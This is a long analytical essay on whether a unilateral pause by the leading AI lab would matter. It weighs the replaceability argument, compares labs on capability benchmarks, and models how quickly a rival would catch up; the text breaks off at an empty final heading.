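# Which developer would take the AI frontier if the leader paused

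## Why the argument depends on the next-best lab

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the United States, the main ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). China also has several strong developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. People in the field call these companies labs, and call the most capable models at any given time the frontier. The leader is the lab with the single most capable model. As of late 2026, Anthropic leads narrowly on most public measures.

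Training a frontier model takes skilled staff and a great deal of computing power from specialised chips (compute). Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. In SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, a model receives a real software project and a real bug report, and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Customers usually reach a frontier model through its developer's servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (its weights) and run the model themselves, so the developer cannot take it back.

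Since at least 2023, people worried about the dangers of AI have asked the labs to pause. A pause here means that the leader stops work that makes its models more capable, but may keep selling its existing models and doing safety research. The usual reply, the replaceability premise, is that another developer would soon reach the same capabilities, so the world would gain little and might end up with a less careful company in front.

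### Who holds the premise, and in what form

The fullest statement of this argument by a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark consider what to do if AI systems become able to design their own successors. They would welcome more time, but warn that a slowdown that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. They write that one lab could pause on its own immediately, but that this would achieve much less than several labs pausing together, because "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they want. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

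Favaro and Clark make two easily confused claims there, one about the least cautious developers and one about the new front-runner. These are the same company only if the least cautious rival is also the most capable, and they do not name either.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and says explicitly that he does not mean a halt. Anthropic commits itself alone to one of the plan's three steps, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Common safety standards and limits on speed need the whole industry in democratic countries, and the last step needs authoritarian governments as well. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a lab slowing down by itself would lose some of that advantage.

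The November essay rejects pausing more firmly and is also bolder about acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and safe development is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. These reasons mention rival states but not OpenAI or Google.

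Yet the same essay announces that Anthropic is moving the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Nobody else has agreed to match this delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" when American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind the American ones.

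Amodei does not think that every week of delay hands the frontier to a worse developer. He wants a law requiring labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), which gives a rough indication of how long it thinks it can hold back alone. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the wait may grow.

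The premise has supporters well beyond Anthropic's management. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a statement asking the US government to support international coordination. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country can slow things down alone. A contributor to the legal publication Lawfare agrees that one lab pausing "would accomplish little". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. In June, OpenAI took a related position based on legitimacy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wanted democratic governments to set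 the rules, and "not private companies acting alone".

Advocates of a unilateral pause expect other labs and governments to react to it. They argue that if Anthropic stopped capability work for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders check, this would put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chiefs have spoken of stopping if others did, and would alarm governments into acting. They also think the labs least likely to follow are too far behind to catch up much in three months.

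Supporters of a pause have another argument, which applies even if no other lab pauses. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. If a sufficiently capable AI system can solve alignment, the next leader will solve it that way too, because no company wants to lose control of its own product. If alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time, it hardly matters which company is in the lead.

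Sceptics reply that a lab can make such a gesture only once and that a worldwide pause is unlikely to follow. On alignment, the dilemma omits intermediate levels of difficulty, where a careful lab may well succeed and a careless one fail. Within that range it matters who leads, and the thing to measure is how much more careful the leader is than the particular lab that would replace it.

### The next candidate for the job

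Philosophers have made this kind of comparison for individual careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. In that case, Sophie's taking the job would save one additional life a week rather than ten.

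The calculation depends on whom the charity would hire instead of Sophie. Even if the average applicant would save only four lives a week, that wouldn't affect Sophie's choice, because the charity wouldn't hire the average applicant.

MacAskill also applies the argument to harmful work, which is closer to the case of the labs. In his example, Sophie considers a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would take the job if she didn't, so she leaves other people worse off only if more carbon dioxide enters the air with her in the job than with her replacement. A lab that defends its work by pointing to its rivals is in Sophie's position.

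A charity with good hiring criteria selects for the quality that matters, so its second choice will usually be almost as good as its first. A race to the frontier differs because it selects for capability, so the second most capable lab could be nearly as careful as the leader or it could be reckless. Finding out requires identifying that lab and examining how careful it is.

The effects of a pause also extend beyond the lab that takes the lead. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls the comparison between a person and their replacement the "Simple Analysis" and faults it for ignoring what happens next. The replacement leaves another post empty, someone else fills that one, and so on, which Todd calls the "Iteration Effect". A proper account adds up the consequences at each step. If the second AI lab moves into first place, the third becomes its closest competitor,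 and how carefully the new leader behaves may depend on which lab that is. The lab that paused still has its staff and chips, and can put them to work on safety.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Todd helped to found, based some of its early advice on replaceability but later gave the idea less weight. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because someone else would have done the job. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having presented the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Sometimes an employer finds no suitable substitute and the post stays empty, and the top candidate is often much better than the next one. The argument also shows only that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, not how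 much smaller. Even if half the harm from a very harmful job would have happened anyway, the other half is still a lot of harm.

Just as a job can stay vacant after someone leaves it, some months might pass after the leader stops before any lab reaches the level the leader would have reached, and that delay may be worth having. The 80,000 Hours post adds a moral objection that no estimate of consequences will remove. It is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. The premise that another lab would take the leader's place affects how much difference a pause would make, but not whether it is permissible for a lab to build something dangerous.

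### The cost of ceding the frontier

A short formula makes the next-best point exact. Let r_L be the risk of catastrophe, in percent, if the leader stays in front. For each rival i, let r_i be the risk with that rival in front and p_i the chance that it is the one to take over, so that the p_i add up to 1. The cost of ceding the frontier is then

**cost = Σ p_i r_i − r_L**

The change in risk from losing the leader is the sum of each rival's risk times its chance of taking over, minus the leader's risk. A pause reduces risk overall if the delay lowers risk by more than this amount.

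The numbers in this example are invented. The leader has a risk of 10, and its four rivals have risks of 11, 12, 20 and 30. The rivals are not equally likely to take the frontier if the leader cedes it. Using the plain mean of their risks, 18.25, would assume equal chances and imply that ceding the frontier adds 8.25 points of risk. The table gives two ways the chances might be divided among the rivals.

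| | Invented risk | Chance of taking over if the careful rivals are strongest | Chance of taking over if the risky rivals are strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 11 | 55% | 3% |
| Lab B | 12 | 35% | 7% |
| Lab C | 20 | 7% | 35% |
| Lab D | 30 | 3% | 55% |
| Expected risk after the takeover | | 12.55 | 24.67 |
| Cost, with the leader at 10 | | 2.55 | 14.67 |

The cost drops from 8.25 to 2.55 when the careful rivals are strongest, and rises to 14.67 when the same four companies have their chances reversed. Each lab is as safe in one column as in the other, so the difference comes from who is likely to win.

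For the delay to break even, the extra time must let safety research cut the risk from the successor, the lab that ends up in front, by enough to offset the added danger. The required cut is about 20 percent in the favourable column, about 45 percent for the average competitor, and about 59 percent in the unfavourable column.

The example also shows that a reckless lab adds little to the sum when it is unlikely to win. If Lab D's risk is set at 100, so that catastrophe is certain if it leads, the figure in the favourable column rises only to 4.65, still well below what the plain average suggested. Justifying fear of the least cautious lab on these grounds therefore requires evidence about its chance of taking the lead as well as about its conduct.

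The formula leaves the user to estimate several things, including the chance that the leader resumes before anyone passes it. If that chance is even, the downside in the favourable column halves, to about 1.3. The length of the lead therefore matters, and estimates of it are short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to use for a pause.

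The r_i should also account for what the former leader does after falling behind. Amodei's case for being in front is that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, which Amodei calls the Race to the Top. Amodei concedes in a footnote to the November essay that a company that is not leading can still do this, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, emphasizes this concession because it weakens the reason for staying ahead. The former leader's continued influence lowers every r_i in the formula, and therefore the cost.

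A harder problem is that the sum counts only the lab in front. A careless developer in fourth place could do great damage once its models were capable enough, no matter who was leading, and this may be what Favaro and Clark mean when they write of the least cautious actors catching up. But the leader's pause does not by itself make this happen sooner. The fourth lab would reach that capability at its own speed, or more slowly if it had been learning from the leader's newer models. The pause can, however, leave no careful lab with a stronger model by then, and Amodei counts well-built AI among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. That defence would be missing if the successor were careless too, but Lab A would provide it if it were the successor.

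### What a rival would capture

"Taking the leader's place" can mean three different things, and a different rival might be best placed for each.

The replaceability premise concerns the most capable model, because new dangers would appear there first. If the leader paused, the other lab with the best combination of compute, staff and existing models would be the most likely to have that model.

A leader that paused could also lose customers, though not necessarily to the lab that took the frontier. A lab can have the best model without selling it widely. Anthropic kept its Mythos model back for four months, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026). A pausing leader may also go on selling its existing models, and could keep many of its customers for a while after a rival had passed it. Those who left might well choose a cheaper model over the most capable one, perhaps an open-weight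 model. The leader would still have a lot of business to lose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of Amodei's first essay, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one.

Winning government contracts depends heavily on the terms a developer will accept. In 2026 Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to allow any legal use of Claude, and the dispute put its defence business in doubt while its models stayed at the frontier. A less careful company with weaker models and fewer conditions could therefore take over the leader's military customers without coming near the frontier. But winning those customers would make it easier for the company to train the most capable model later, because revenue pays for compute.

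## Which lab is second, and by how much

Working out who would take over from a paused leader starts with ranking the labs' models, and a single benchmark can't do that for long. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a benchmark separates models only while their scores fall somewhere in the middle, because models of different ability can all score zero on a test that is too hard or 100 percent on one that is too easy. Models now improve so fast that they soon move out of that middle range.

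### How many tests become one score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets round this by stitching benchmarks together into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model need not have taken all of them. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. They combine like this:

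**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4), but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

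Epoch then fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the whole collection of results. This produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the mean of that range as the model's score, with a 90 percent interval around it. The raw numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

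Almost all the information about who is ahead today comes from the hardest benchmarks, because the top models should score nearly the same on older tests. By the formula, a model at 174 should score 99.8 percent on ARC-AGI and a model at 169 should score 99.3 percent.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. It gives every model the same nine tests and takes a weighted average of the scores. In version 5.0.1 of the index, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm chooses these weights itself, whereas Epoch infers from the data how informative each benchmark is.

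AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, is one of the most heavily weighted components, at 15 percent. For part of the grading, AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the results feed an Elo rating, like those used in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds only 0.75 points to the overall index. The judges are Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the three leading labs' products help grade one another. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of all three to limit favouritism.

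### Measuring work instead of test scores

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the non-profit evaluator METR, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR times paid professionals doing the tasks, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and GPT-5 usually finishes them faster.

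Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and by May 2026 they were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and some that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

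The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts at more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

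Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the Remote Labor Index among the inputs to the ECI, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. GDPx, a newer benchmark, is a useful cross-check. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say the research firm SemiAnalysis and specialist partners built its 206 difficult tasks, which cover 11 fields, from chip design to law.

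### The standing in November 2026

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Fable 5.2: 174 (9 November) | GPT-6.2 Astra: roughly tied (17 November) | Behind both |
| Artificial Analysis index | Fable 5.2: first, with 65 (11 November) | GPT-6.2 Astra: second (17 November) | Gemini 4 Neon: third (18 November) |
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2: 41.3% (9 November) | GPT-6 Astra: about 21% (9 November) | Gemini 3 Pro: 1.25% (a model from November 2025) |
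| GDPx (26 November) | Fable 5.2: 16.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 10.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places on the ECI, the Artificial Analysis index and GDPx, though GDPx reverses their order. Whichever of the two is the leader, the other is the obvious runner-up.

The second-best model is sometimes another product of the leading lab. In Anthropic's results for the Remote Labor Index, its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 21 percent, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase and another test in which a judge grades the finished work. A pause at Anthropic would cover all its models, so a search for the successor has to exclude Opus.

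Google's position is less clear. Kan and colleagues consider Gemini decisively behind both rivals in nearly every field. Its best GDPx score is a little over half of OpenAI's, and GDPx probably understates the rivals' lead, because safety filters block some of Fable's and Astra's attempts at biology, cybersecurity and alignment tasks. But Kan and colleagues also mention that some users call Gemini 4 Neon the best model in the world, and Artificial Analysis found Neon about as good as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task.

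SpaceXAI has slipped. Its Grok 4.3 ranked twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index on 7 June 2026, 8.2 points behind the leader, according to the copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026).

METR's time horizons are little help in ranking the labs. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That indicates the level of the top group but not which lab leads it. METR also skips some important models and warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable ones.

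### How often first place changes hands

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the day before Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested it on programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon scored higher on the ECI, 166 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the two tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index.

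Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. It held that place for 12 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and took first place on both that index and the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. It roughly matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI and took first place on GDPx, but came second on the Artificial Analysis index. Google's fourth release in seven weeks, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November and did not take first place on any of the three measures.

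Leads were somewhat longer in 2025. The scores and dates in this table come from Epoch AI, and the durations follow from the dates.

| Model at the top of the ECI | Lab | Score | Took first place | Lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.0 | 25 March 2025 | 22 days |
| o3 | OpenAI | 146.8 | 16 April 2025 | 84 days |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | 9 July 2025 | 29 days |
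| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 154.0 | 18 November 2025 | Still first in mid-December |

The four completed leads averaged about 60 days, but that average depends on counting Grok 4's 0.7-point margin over o3 as a change of leader. Their intervals overlap almost entirely. If that result counts as a tie, OpenAI led without a break from April to November, for 216 days. Anthropic, the leader a year later, does not appear in the table.

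In early 2026 different models led the two indexes. Gemini 3 Pro had ended 2025 ahead of GPT-5.2 on the ECI, but *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 came first, with 51, when the Artificial Analysis index moved to version 4.0. By 7 June Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led that index with 61.4, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 60.2.

Artificial Analysis changes its tests as models outgrow them, and scores from different versions don't share a scale, so GPT-6 Astra's later score of 53 isn't evidence of a collapse. The scores also can't be used to plot a long trend, which makes the ECI the better starting point for converting a gap in points into a gap in time.

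### From points to months

The usual conversion divides the gap by the speed at which the best score has been rising:

**gap in months = 12 × (leader's score − runner-up's score) ÷ yearly rise in the best score**

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Fable 5.2 at 174, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the 5-point lead equals about 4.3 months of progress.

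Two other estimates are similar. The best ECI score rose by 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Fable 5.2 a year later, or five points every three months. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched, and Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months.

The Remote Labor Index offers another check. Its top score rose from 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent in a little over a year, doubling about every three months. Fable 5.2's 41 percent is about twice GPT-6 Astra's 21 percent, so the gap between them is again around three months. If scores follow a logistic curve, as the ECI assumes, the gap is about 3.6 months.

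Yet on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up. OpenAI must have had the new model almost ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, since it could not have done four months of research in eight days.

The conversion estimates how long the frontier as a whole usually takes to rise by five points. But a single lab's public score stays flat between releases and then jumps, so the gap on a given day depends heavily on which lab released a model last. The Remote Labor Index comparison has the same flaw because it sets Anthropic's newest model against OpenAI's previous one.

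Calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, gives a different result. Fable 5.1 had scored below GPT-6 Astra, so judging by public models, Anthropic reached OpenAI's level only on 9 November, the day it moved ahead. OpenAI's calendar lag that day was zero, while the conversion gave 4.3 months.

### Testing the conversion on 2025

Epoch's 2025 scores allow a fairer test. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 with a score of 146.8. The table shows each rival's gap on that day, converted into months at a rate of 14 points a year, and the time the rival actually took to release a model within one point of o3.

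| Lab | Best score on 16 April 2025 | Gap by conversion | Time actually taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 144.0 | 2.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Anthropic | 141.6 | 4.4 months | 5.5 months |
| xAI | 140.7 | 5.2 months | 2.8 months |

The conversion gives catch-up times of about the right size and correctly puts Google first. But xAI took little more than half the time the conversion suggests, and it caught up well before Anthropic despite starting further back. These are only three cases, and OpenAI kept working throughout, so the times would not apply directly to a leader that had paused.

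Even with a perfect conversion from points to months, the estimated lead would only be as accurate as the scores. In December 2025, the 90 percent interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 159.4, and the one for GPT-5.2 ran from 148.8 to 157.2. Each interval is about eight points wide, which equals about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. If the errors in the two scores were independent, even a five-point gap between such models could be measurement error. Models scored on the same tests probably share some of their error, which would make the gap more certain.

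Scores also change after publication. Epoch fits all its data together, so new results for one model can shift another's score. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis and 169 by November. Those three points correspond to two and a half months, more than half of the lead that Fable 5.2 then appeared to have.

The Remote Labor Index gap is too large to be sampling error. With 240 projects, a score of 41 percent has a margin of sampling error of about six points either way. The software around the model also affects scores. The Center for AI Safety had improved the tools its agents used by the time *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Fable 5 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic, which ran the model at high effort.

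O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. Kan and colleagues find that OpenAI's models give the best GDPx results at almost every price, so a ranking at a fixed budget might well put OpenAI first.

Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no good unit. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so a five-point step at 170 may be a larger or smaller advance than one at 140. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

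The rate at which models improve is easier to estimate than their time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift every model's horizon the same way, so it should affect the order of the labs much less.

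High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### Models the public has not seen

The ranking that matters for a pause includes models that labs have trained but not released, because these can be far enough ahead to change the order. Epoch AI dates the announcement of o3 to 20 December 2024, almost four months before its release. If models are ranked by announcement date, OpenAI was already ahead when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to take the lead in March 2025. Anthropic's delay with Mythos was also about four months. At 14 points a year, four months of progress is 4.7 points, nearly as much as Fable 5.2's lead on the day it came out.

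A lab can therefore rank second on its released models while having the best model in private. The reverse is also possible, since a lab that releases everything quickly will look stronger than an equal that waits. Google's Carbon was an intermediate case because its score was public but only a restricted list of users had access.

The labs' own measurements have no common scale, so they don't establish which lab is second or by how much. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on one of Anthropic's model cards, Anthropic runs a private version of the ECI with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores from the private version are not directly comparable with the public ones.

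OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their staff use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with the task lengths that forecasters derive from ECI scores. At 80 percent reliability, the forecasters' task lengths are 33 times those from OpenAI's figures and 41 times those from Google's. So a lead on public tests may be worth much less in a lab's own research, which produces the next model.

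Outside groups sometimes test a model before its release, as Epoch and METR did with Claude Mythos Preview. But METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and the testing alone usually takes at least one to two weeks.

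## How long a pause takes to give up the lead

People use "the lead" for two different lengths of time. One is calendar lag, which is how long the follower has trailed the leader on a chart of past scores. The other is catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today. Catch-up time is the one that matters for a pause, but it has to be estimated because it depends on how fast the follower will progress from now on.

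The pause needed to give up a lead is as long as the lead itself only when the follower progresses as fast as the leader did. A follower that is six months behind but progresses twice as fast will catch up in three months.

### If the follower's pace does not change

Suppose the follower carries on exactly as before, neither pushing harder because first place is open nor easing off. Then

**catch-up time = gap ÷ follower's pace**

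The gap on the ECI was 5 points when Fable 5.2 came out. If the leader paused, a follower gaining 14 points a year would close that gap in 4.3 months, the figure given in the previous section.

A three-month pause would let this follower gain 3.5 points. The leader would restart 1.5 points ahead, and the frontier would be three months late. If the leader paused for a year, the follower would pass it after 4.3 months and be 9 points ahead by the end. The frontier would start rising again as soon as the follower took the lead. If the follower kept gaining 14 points a year, every later level would arrive 4.3 months late, no matter how long the old leader paused.

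A pause delays the frontier by its own length or by the catch-up time, whichever is shorter. Favaro and Clark's objection that a lone pause changes the front-runner applies only to pauses longer than the catch-up time, because the same lab still leads after a shorter one.

The leader would need to resume training some time before its lead runs out, because it can't produce a new model on the day it restarts. If it waits until the lead is almost gone, a rival's next release will probably take first place.

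### If the follower has been copying

The sum above counts all of the follower's progress as its own work, but some of it comes from diffusion, meaning that the follower learns from the leader or copies it. A writer for Lawfare observes that when an AI leader speeds up, its competitors often speed up as a result. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

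A leader who stops therefore also slows the labs behind it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if American companies had weaker models and algorithms. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the question should be how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It separates what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what China derives from America, including smuggled chips, espionage and the help Chinese researchers get from American models.

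The effect on catch-up time is easy to work out if copying shrinks in proportion to the gap. Let G be the gap, a the follower's pace from its own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. Once the leader has stopped, the gap changes at the rate

**dG/dt = −(a + δG)**

If the same follower, 5 points behind and gaining 1.17 points a month, gets a third of its pace from copying, its own research supplies 0.78 points a month and copying supplies 0.39. Since 0.39 is 7.8 percent of the 5-point gap, δ is 0.078. Copying adds only 0.19 points a month once the gap has halved, and almost nothing just before the follower draws level.

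Solving the equation for the moment when G reaches zero gives

**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the start, here one half. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and dividing by 0.078 gives 5.2 months. That is 1.22 times the simple answer of 4.3. In general the multiplier is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u, a result that the economist Gan (2026) proves in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

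| Share of the follower's pace that comes from copying | Multiplier | Catch-up time for a 4.3-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.3 months |
| One third | 1.22 | 5.2 months |
| Two thirds | 1.65 | 7.1 months |
| Four fifths | 2.01 | 8.6 months |

Once the follower takes the lead, it has nobody ahead to copy, so its progress in this example slows from 14 points a year to 9.3. It would reach a level 5 points above the old leader's about 7.4 months later than the old leader would have. The delay can therefore be longer than the catch-up time if the follower is slower on its own than the old leader was.

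### Gan's follower

Gan builds the same idea into a larger model of two rival countries during a period when AI increasingly automates AI research. Capability F runs from 0, when AI can do all machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and it spends about 15 of them on the first half. The follower's capability F_B rises at the speed

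**a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)**

The term before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which speeds up over time for two reasons. First, computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity (the e^(γt) factor) doubles every year. Second, better AI makes research more productive. The φ factor represents this and rises tenfold between capability 0 and 1. The last term is copying, which falls to zero when the follower catches up.

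In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that halts. The 12-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland and colleagues write for. Gan reports the group's judgment that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

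Gan calculates what would have to be true for both judgments to hold. Copying would have to close 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. In a simpler version with constant speeds, the copied share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. If China's labs do most of their own research, they should catch up in well under a year. Anthropic attributes their closeness to loopholes in export controls and to large-scale distillation, but that doesn't establish that copying supplies anywhere near 81 percent of their progress.

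The next table keeps the six-month lag but varies the source of the follower's progress. The second column compares the follower's own research with the research the leader would be doing at the same capability and date.

| Progress from copying at the start | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time | Catch-up time if both sides pause for a year first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 months |
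| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 5.9 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 0%, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |

In the first four rows, a follower that copies less catches up sooner because Gan holds its initial speed fixed. Less copying therefore means more research of its own, and progress from that research doesn't fade as the gap closes. When Gan instead halves the rate of copying and leaves everything else unchanged, the catch-up time rises from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3.

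In the bottom row, a follower six months behind needs only 4.4 months. It is repeating work that the leader did over the past six months with fewer chips than either of them has now. If capacity doubles every year, the leader's work over the last L months is proportional to 1 − 2^(−L/12), and the follower's over the next T months to 2^(T/12) − 1. Setting these equal gives

**2^(T/12) = 2 − 2^(−L/12)**

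When L is 6, the right-hand side is 1.293 and T is 4.4 months. The φ factor cancels because both sides pass through the same capability levels.

### Firms a few weeks apart

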